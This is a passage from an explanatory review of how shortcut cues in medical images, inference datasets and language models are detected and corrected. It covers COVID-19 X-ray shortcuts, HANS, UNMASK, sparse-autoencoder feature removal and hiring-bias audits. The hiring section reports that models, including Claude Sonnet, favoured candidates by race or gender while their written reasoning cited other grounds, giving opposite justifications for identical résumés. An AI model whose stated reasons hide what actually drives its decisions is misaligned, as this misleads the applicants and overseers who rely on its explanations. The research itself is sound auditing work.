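3. Certify the detector on COVID-19 images in which sharpness should not predict the label. Its AUC should be about 0.5 on the original images, and close to 1 after the researchers alter the sharpness of the positive ones.
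4. Apply the detector to a new collection. If it can separate positive from negative images, a classifier could do so too without learning anything about COVID-19.

The first part of the certification matters because COVID-19 itself changes how lungs look in an X-ray, so a detector that responded to these changes would raise a false alarm in any collection. For this test, Zhang and colleagues used images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that collected positive and negative images at the same hospitals in the same period.

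They then repeated the procedure for contrast. The table shows the AUCs of both detectors. The last row gives the results of a separate test of whether the detectors can distinguish real X-rays from synthetic ones.

| Collection | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford (certification) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
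| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real and synthetic X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The contrast detector's AUC was far below 0.5, which is as informative as one far above it, so the detector separated real from synthetic X-rays almost perfectly. Among the COVID-19 collections, only COVIDx, a public one, had a clear problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the other three as free of these shortcuts, although some of the AUCs for those collections differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. These differences are small and similar to the one for sharpness at Henry Ford.

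A classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its internal test but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. One trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three. Anyone choosing by internal AUC would have picked the one that did worse on the other collections. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, so the first classifier's drop in AUC does not prove that it used sharpness or contrast.

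Each detector covers only the property it was trained to detect. The certification also assumes that the Henry Ford collection has no such shortcut. Consistent results at other hospitals support this assumption, but DeGrave and colleagues show that a shared shortcut could also produce them.

Text is an easier cue to deal with because software can remove it. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise the direction of an X-ray. Those trained on the original images became significantly less accurate once the researchers removed the text, evidence that they had relied on it. Networks trained on images without text performed well.

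Image metadata is a less reliable basis for an audit. Selby and colleagues found that a standard description field gave the view direction for only 56.5% of the X-rays. In 2.9% of those cases, relying on the field would have meant labeling a side view as frontal.

### Hiding the anatomy

Masking requires knowing which part of the image should matter, but not suspecting a particular cue. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied it to PadChest, the collection that supplied the Spanish negative images in the COVID-19 study. They made five versions of the X-rays: the whole image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangle around the lungs, only the lungs, and only the rectangle. They trained networks on each version to recognise five conditions and tested each network on all five versions.

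If a network trained on images without the lungs still performs well, the data contain cues elsewhere in the image. A separate test is whether a network trained on whole images still performs well when the lungs are missing, which would show that it can use such cues.

For effusion, or fluid around the lungs, networks trained and tested on the same version of the images had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93. The lowest AUC for networks trained on images without the rectangle was 0.74, for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs.

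Some of this may be legitimate, because fluid can be visible outside the outline of the lungs and an enlarged heart certainly is. The rectangle removes more of this evidence, though its size still gives some information about the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to examine masked images. Those without the lungs or without the rectangle included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. This suggests that the networks mostly used cues that doctors would not.

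Training on the lungs alone did not solve the problem. Those networks had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 on X-rays from an American hospital, although this was a hard test because the American images were whole X-rays and the training data had included none.

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that detect glaucoma, using 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for this disease in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the disc's size with that of the cup, a hollow inside it. The AUC was 0.68 with whole images and 0.78 with only the disc. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle around the disc was removed instead. These networks seemed to need the part of the image that doctors use, so masking gave no sign of a shortcut.

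But the networks may have relied on the size of the disc, which alone does not indicate glaucoma. To test this in the network trained only on discs, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images and left the healthy images unchanged. The AUC rose to 1.0, which shows that the network responded to the size of the visible area, although the enlarged area also included some tissue around the disc. A network trained on whole photographs might behave differently.

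SHAP could not reveal this problem. It highlighted the disc, as it should for a sound network, but did not show whether the network was using the cup or only the disc's size. It also highlighted the edges of the photographs, which differed between the three cameras.

SHAP was more useful for the chest X-rays with a visible object. It showed that a pacemaker contributed to a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. When the lungs were missing, it highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues also warn that SHAP may miss cues that cover the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

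### Patients without a chest drain

Masking the lungs would not isolate a treatment device that lies across them. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained to recognise pneumothorax and 13 other conditions in the American hospital's X-rays.

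A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

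An invented example shows how overall accuracy can hide such a gap. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a pneumothorax.

| Group | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 760 | 756 | 99.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 944 | 94.4% |

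The detector is right for 94.4% of patients but misses 24 of the 40 untreated cases. Dividing the patients only by whether they have a drain would make the detector seem to work better without one, since accuracy would be 96.5% for patients without a drain and 86% for those with one. Accuracy is higher without a drain because most of those patients are healthy and easy to classify. The audit therefore has to divide patients by both drain status and label.

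A gap between subgroups can also have causes other than a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied another network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are harder to see. An untreated pneumothorax might also be harder to see than a treated one.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence about chest drains. It compared how well networks detected pneumothorax in men and women, who had drains at different rates. With the natural mix of cases, performance differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the training and test data by drain, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Drains appear to explain much of the original difference, though some may remain.

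In fairness audits, a performance gap between patient groups may come from differences in their cases. To avoid this, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

### Searching for subgroups automatically

Noticing the missing drains took a radiologist's time and some luck. Slice discovery methods instead search for subgroups with many errors. They take each image's embedding, the list of activations a network produces for that image, and look for groups of similar embeddings.

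In a simple version, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the embeddings of all the pneumothorax cases from the network's last layer before the output and grouped them into two to five clusters. They then compared clusters that had more than 100 images each and very different error rates. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. Someone looking at the images in both clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains.

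The same method failed on X-rays of arms and hands. The network was much better at recognising metal hardware, such as screws and plates (AUC 0.98), than degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76). Hardware appeared in 29% of images in the high-error cluster and 26% in the other, while joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%, so neither difference would have led anyone to the right subgroups.

*Domino* (2022) extends this approach. It embeds the images with a model that represents pictures and text together, clusters them by both their similarity and the classifier's errors, and generates a description of each cluster in ordinary language. For the pneumothorax cases, a useful description might be "X-ray without a chest tube".

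Such a description is only a hypothesis about the cause of the errors. *Slicing Through Bias* shows how to test one. Its slices differed in how many patients had drains, so the researchers suspected a shortcut and tested for it by balancing the data. They also knew of earlier research on drains, though, so this does not show that the slices alone would have been enough to suggest the shortcut.

Clustering can fail if the embeddings don't distinguish the relevant images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how hospitals take X-rays. These differences may still cause errors without the affected images forming a cluster. The problem should be smaller for shortcuts such as chest drains, since a network can't rely on a drain without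 representing it somewhere. But the drain may account for only a small part of the embedding, and if the embeddings come from a separate model, they may not represent it at all.

### Thirteen detectors on the same embeddings

If one method can miss a shortcut, several might do better together. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 methods in one software package and tested 13 that work on embeddings alone. They include probes, clustering and comparisons of predictions between groups. The package looks for information about an attribute A, such as the patient's sex, that remains in the embeddings E after accounting for the label Y:

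$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It is greater than zero if the embeddings still help predict sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

Cajas and colleagues first tested 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings in which they controlled how strongly an attribute was present. Five methods flagged a weak signal and eight flagged a strong one, but three flagged every set of embeddings, even those with no signal. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms but also missed the weak signal.

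On real chest X-rays, the methods often disagreed. In CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the network that produced the embeddings. In another collection, MIMIC-CXR, five or six flagged sex and five flagged race. Probes detected sex easily but did not detect race in either collection, while some other methods flagged both.

Cajas and colleagues suggest that the disagreement reflects how a network represents each attribute. Sex may correspond to a single direction in the embeddings, which a linear probe can find, while information about race may be spread in a more complicated way. An auditor who used only linear probes would then wrongly conclude that the embeddings contain no information about race.

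This is possible, but false alarms may explain much of the disagreement. The researchers name five methods that flagged attributes in many of the clinical tests. Three of them flag everything. A fourth raised false alarms on all artificial embeddings with 512 dimensions, and at least some of the real embeddings are larger, with 768. If these were also the five methods that flagged race in MIMIC-CXR, only the fifth, a clustering method, provides much evidence. These counts are weak support for the claim that networks can recognise race in X-rays, though other research may show that they can.

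Even perfect agreement would not show that a classifier relies on sex or race, as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the cue and the label never differ

The formula also shows a limit of every subgroup audit. If the attribute always matches the label, the label already reveals the attribute and the embeddings add no information about it, so the conditional mutual information is zero however strongly the network relies on the attribute.

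In the first COVID-19 collection, every positive image came from the online repository and every negative image from the American hospital, so two of the four combinations of source and label are empty. A network that recognised the disease perfectly and one that recognised only the source would classify every image identically, so neither a radiologist nor a clustering method could tell them apart by comparing their errors. Waterbirds avoids this problem because half of its test images show a bird on the wrong background.

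A few exceptions may not be enough to estimate the detection rate reliably. In the invented example, the detector found 16 of 40 untreated cases, so its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 55%. With only four untreated cases, one more miss would lower the measured rate by 25 percentage points.

The best solution is to collect the missing cases. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. If that isn't possible, someone who suspects a particular cue can create the missing cases by editing images, as the researchers did when they put the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one.

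## Negation words and word overlap in text classifiers

Missing cases are usually easier to create by editing text than by editing X-rays, because deleting a word leaves no visible trace and a program can check that the word is gone. Much of the research on shortcuts in text concerns natural language inference, a task in which a classifier decides how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise.

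If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the right label is entailment. The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so its label is neutral. The label for "The pets are sitting on a couch" is contradiction.

### Predicting the label from half of the question

These sentences come from the instructions for SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether hypotheses written this way reveal their labels. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occur in them. Without the premise, it should do little better than always choosing the most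 common label.

| Test set | Most common label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Gururangan and colleagues call the cues behind these results annotation artefacts. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" indicate contradiction, probably because negating a statement is a quick way to contradict it. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" indicate entailment, and workers may have picked up both from the example in the instructions. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. No single word explains much of the result. Even the most frequent of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MultiNLI appeared in only 7.6% of contradictions.

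To study models rather than the data, the researchers split the test examples into easy ones, which the simple classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. A model that used only the simple classifier's cues would get almost none of the hard examples right, so these models must also have used the premise.

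*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models contain artefacts, as those written by crowd workers do. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models produce similar artefacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model's top features for contradiction were still the negation words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

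### When every word matches

Gururangan and colleagues noticed another cue, which involves both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word in the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

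McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three assumptions of this kind. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The assumptions give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, after training on MultiNLI.

| Assumption: the premise entails | Example where it fails | Accuracy where it holds | Accuracy where it fails |
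|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the standard MultiNLI test but far below chance on examples where the assumptions fail. Crowd workers got only 76% of the examples right, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not lean towards entailment.

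The training data contained few examples that would steer BERT away from the first assumption. MultiNLI has 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of this gain probably came from memorising templates. When the added data included passive sentences only as examples of non-entailment, BERT got every entailed passive wrong.

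### Letting a language model suggest the patterns

HANS can only test assumptions that someone has thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such assumptions. It gives a language model, GPT-4o, batches of 40 unlabeled training examples and asks for surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any example, such as "the hypothesis contains one of these words". The program gives the same answer every time, whereas a description in ordinary language would leave room for interpretation.

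GPT-4o produced 625 candidate rules from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote those that did not. The pipeline then removed duplicates and faulty rules, leaving 172.

The next step tests whether a rule is associated with a particular label, using an odds ratio to measure the strength of the association. In their introduction, Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction, but in their detailed results that figure is for a rule covering 21 negation words, including "never". Their published percentages correspond to the following counts in 1,500 held-out examples, 500 for each label.

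| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Other label | Odds of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a negation word | 158 | 139 | 158 / 139 = 1.14 |
| Contains none | 342 | 861 | 342 / 861 = 0.40 |

The odds ratio is 1.14 divided by 0.40, or 2.86 before rounding. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link between negation words and contradiction. The probability of contradiction is 53% with a negation word and 28% without one, so a negation word makes contradiction a little less than twice as likely, not 2.86 times as likely.

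Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a table. It keeps the totals fixed and imagines dealing out the labels at random. The probability that exactly a of the 297 hypotheses with a negation word would be contradictions is then

$$P(a)=\frac{\binom{500}{a}\binom{1000}{297-a}}{\binom{1500}{297}}$$

The expected count is about 99, a third of 297. The p-value is the total probability of all tables at least as unlikely as the observed one, and it is tiny for a count of 158.

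With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level even if no rule had any link to a label. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{516}$$

It keeps that test and every test before it, so the expected share of false discoveries among the kept tests is at most 5%. The pipeline runs this step on 70% of the examples, then repeats the kept tests on the other 30%. A rule must pass both times with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ten best-scoring rules go on to the next step.

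### From the data to the model

The first step that involves the classifier is a screen of examples where the pattern and the label disagree, such as the 139 hypotheses that contain a negation word but don't contradict the premise. The negation rule passes if the classifier labels these hypotheses contradictions more often than those in a control group without negation words. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with stronger general training on text. Passing is weak evidence that a classifier relies on the pattern, since sentences with negation may resemble contradictions in other ways.

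The last test therefore edits the sentences. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern disappears but the right label stays the same. For example, with the premise "The shop opens every day", it might change "The shop is never open" to "The shop is permanently closed". The program checks that the rule no longer applies, and Qwen3-32B works out the label of the new pair without being told the old one. The effect is the change in the classifier's probability for the label y that goes with the pattern:

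$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x)$$

If the probability of contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the change is −15 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a rule as confirmed if the average fall is more than 3 points and statistically significant. They confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and each model's confirmed rules were the same in three training runs. The table shows seven of the rules, with the average change in BERT.

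| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
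| "All", "never" or similar in both, but a negative one in only one of them | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pipeline rediscovered word overlap and negation without anyone naming them in advance. The nine confirmed rules represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because many of them are related. Of the ten rules tested, three concern word overlap, one concerns length, and six are variations on negation and words like "always". When several patterns occur in one example, the edit removes them all at once. Every pair that fits the rule about "there" and "no" also contains a negation word, so the effect measured for that rule may come entirely from the negation.

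A strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as a sign of this, but it is poor evidence. The fall of 7.4 points is about as large as the one for negation words, which they did confirm. The test for the last row failed mainly because only 27 edited pairs were available. They calculate that, with so few pairs, it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

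### The same data, different shortcuts

The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are more informative, because both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same edited sentences. On the 78 pairs for the rule about "there" and "no", BERT's probability of contradiction fell clearly, while RoBERTa's hardly changed. For the other two rules confirmed only for BERT, the samples are small and RoBERTa may still be weakly affected, so Ravuru and Srivastava's word "immune" is too strong.

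The difference is much larger on HANS. On pairs where the words match but the first assumption fails, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. BERT's accuracy also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Its 9.5% is an average of three such runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

Similarly, one classifier trained on the horse photographs relied on the copyright tag and another ignored it. An audit of the data can therefore show which shortcuts are available, but each trained model must be tested to see whether it uses them. A stronger model isn't always safer. RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS but slightly worse on the weakest subgroup of CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

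### Using the rules to correct a classifier

The rules can also sort training examples into the groups that many correction methods would otherwise need people to label. The most successful correction on HANS trains BERT alongside a small helper model whose only input is which rules apply to each example. The helper accounts for whatever the rules can predict, so training pushes BERT more toward learning the rest. The method also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

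This raised BERT's accuracy on all of HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's result is still modest, since always answering "entailment" would score 50%. When the hypothesis repeated an unbroken run of words from the premise but didn't follow from it, BERT was right only 19% of the time after the correction.

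CivilComments performance is measured by worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, and two labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups made from the discovered rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Although the pipeline never saw the identity labels, the rules covered all the identities except male and female.

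Part of this gain came from the discovery step. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced their rules with the single words most closely tied to the labels, and kept the same statistical tests, the result was 68.2%. But with the helper-model approach, groups based on single words did better than the discovered rules (69.3% against 66.0%), so the rules' advantage depends on the correction method. They also applied the discovery steps to the preference data used to train reward models.

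### What the edits leave open

For film reviews, the pipeline found rules about words such as "excellent" and "stupid", with average odds ratios of about 5. It could test 13 of these rules on BERT and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because such words are part of the task and not a shortcut.

I think the result has a simpler explanation. An edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, so it must express the same opinion in other words. BERT evidently handled the replacements correctly, so it does not depend on those particular words, though it may well have used them in the original review.

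The results on CivilComments confirm that the test doesn't separate shortcuts from good reasons. The rule with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot", and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are a sensible reason to call a comment toxic, so someone still has to decide which of the confirmed patterns the classifier should ignore.

The edits may also change more than the pattern. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits of the inference examples and found that 45 had clearly kept their label. In the others the meaning had drifted, for instance from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten drifted and each drifted edit lowered the probability of the old label by 50 points, the average probability would fall by 5 points, which is above the threshold of 3 and more than half of the effect for negation words. Removing word overlap also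 requires paraphrasing, and an entailment between sentences with few words in common may be harder to recognise even for a model that reasons correctly.

Rules that fit on one line can describe only surface patterns. A classifier that relies on a comment's topic or style could pass every test, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which cues these models use. This makes the models good for checking the pipeline, but both date from before 2020 and are tiny by current standards. The results give little evidence of how often the pipeline would find something new in a modern language model.

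### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Like the subgroup audits of chest X-rays, UNMASK has trouble with a cue that always matches the label. If every nurse in the training data were a woman and every professor a man, there would be no examples to screen. The pipeline might not even reach the screen, because it discards any rule that applies to more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition. It would probably discard a rule that looks for "she".

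Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, dealt with exactly this case by looking inside the model. They used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and a collection of professional biographies called Bias in Bios. From its internal activations, they trained a linear classifier to tell male professors from female nurses. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Break the model's activations down into features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite them as sums of a few learned directions.
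2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep the most important ones.
3. Have a person look at texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Switch off the irrelevant features and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The effect of a feature with activation a is the change in some measure m of the classifier's performance when the feature is set to zero:

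$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=m(x\mid a=0)-m(x)$$

Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it with integrated gradients, applied to the model's internal features instead of the input words. They judged 55 of the 67 remaining features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the classifier's two answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no connection.

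| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After the correction and retraining, it did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. The correction depended on sparse features. Single neurons were so hard to interpret that the researchers gave up judging them, and even when they used gender labels to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

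Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when its users don't know the unwanted signal in advance. The method doesn't require that knowledge, but this experiment didn't test whether it works without it, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset around gender. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have kept some of the 55 features. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and inspection would have missed any shortcut there.

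Later work has mostly turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model and calculates

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

where A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl its accuracy after the features are switched off, and A_oracle that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means that the correction closed the whole gap. The original experiment, without retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

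*SAEBench* (2025) includes this score in a general benchmark to check whether an autoencoder has separate features for separate concepts, such as gender and profession. It also adds Amazon product reviews to the biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same score to assess combinations of autoencoders.

The choice of autoencoder can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment on Pythia-70M with an autoencoder fine-tuned to capture rarer concepts, and worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. The general-purpose autoencoder had apparently missed some of the classifier's information about gender, or mixed it with information about the professions.

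## Hidden preferences of language models that judge applicants

Unlike the biography classifier, which could only output a label, a large language model can also write out reasons for its decision. Researchers have tested whether those reasons show what the model relies on, using models that act as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. They changed one attribute of an applicant, such as the race suggested by a name, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the written reasoning mentioned the attribute.

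### Job applicants who differ only in name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took more than a hundred real résumés of IT workers and varied only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The models then decided whether to interview each candidate. They tested commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet) and four open models whose activations anyone can inspect and change (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B).

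Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness. The instructions worked well in simple prompts, as earlier research had found. In the open models, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap grew from about 2 points to nearly 12. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. The table shows how many percentage points more often the commercial models chose Black candidates than white ones, averaged over the four instructions.

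| Model | Simple prompt, yes or no | Company details, yes or no | Company details, with reasoning | Company details and top 10%, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the gap disappeared when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. This fits Gemini's results well, but GPT-4o kept more than half of its gap. The Claude figures are harder to compare, because the yes-or-no answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet and the reasoning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

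Every clear gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity in Meta's description, which they had suspected were the cause. The gaps also favoured the same groups with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. They read the reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision flipped, and again found no mention of either. In one case, Claude's stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her skills from government work were transferable. Its stated reasons for rejecting Todd Baker, who had the same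 résumé, included that most of his experience was in government and the military.

Removing names may not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with an alumni group, the open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory. The average gap reached 7.6 points in Mistral. The universities also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't show that the models inferred a candidate's race.

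### Neutralising race and gender in the activations

Karvonen and Marks also looked for race and gender inside the open models, using short made-up scenarios about people of different groups instead of résumés. Their method has four steps, which they carried out at every layer:

1. Average the model's activations over the scenarios about each group, for example Black people and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
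3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, shift every activation v to that midpoint along u:

$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u$$

For example, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups' average positions along it are 2 and 4, so b is 3. An activation of (5, 2.5) has the position 3 + 2 = 5, which is 2 above b. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.8, 0.9), whose position is 3. After this correction, the activations for a résumé that suggests a Black candidate and one that suggests a white candidate have the same position along u.

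The direction comes from a difference between averages, like the pattern-CAV for skin lesions. The researchers shifted activations to the midpoint because setting the position to zero had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in all cases and typically to under 1%. It also worked for the university affiliations, even though the directions came from scenarios that stated people's race or hinted at it through their names. This supports the explanation that the models inferred race from the university.

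But the upper limit of 2.5% applies to averages over the four instructions, in which opposite gaps can cancel out. With Meta's details, the corrected Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, and the average over all four was 0.7 points. Each figure comes from about 220 pairs, so some of this variation may be chance.

The correction also made Gemma-3 12B accept more candidates of both races. The model had accepted about 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black ones, and afterwards it accepted about 67% of both. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, while the other models' scores fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot use it.

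### A search for preferences that nobody named

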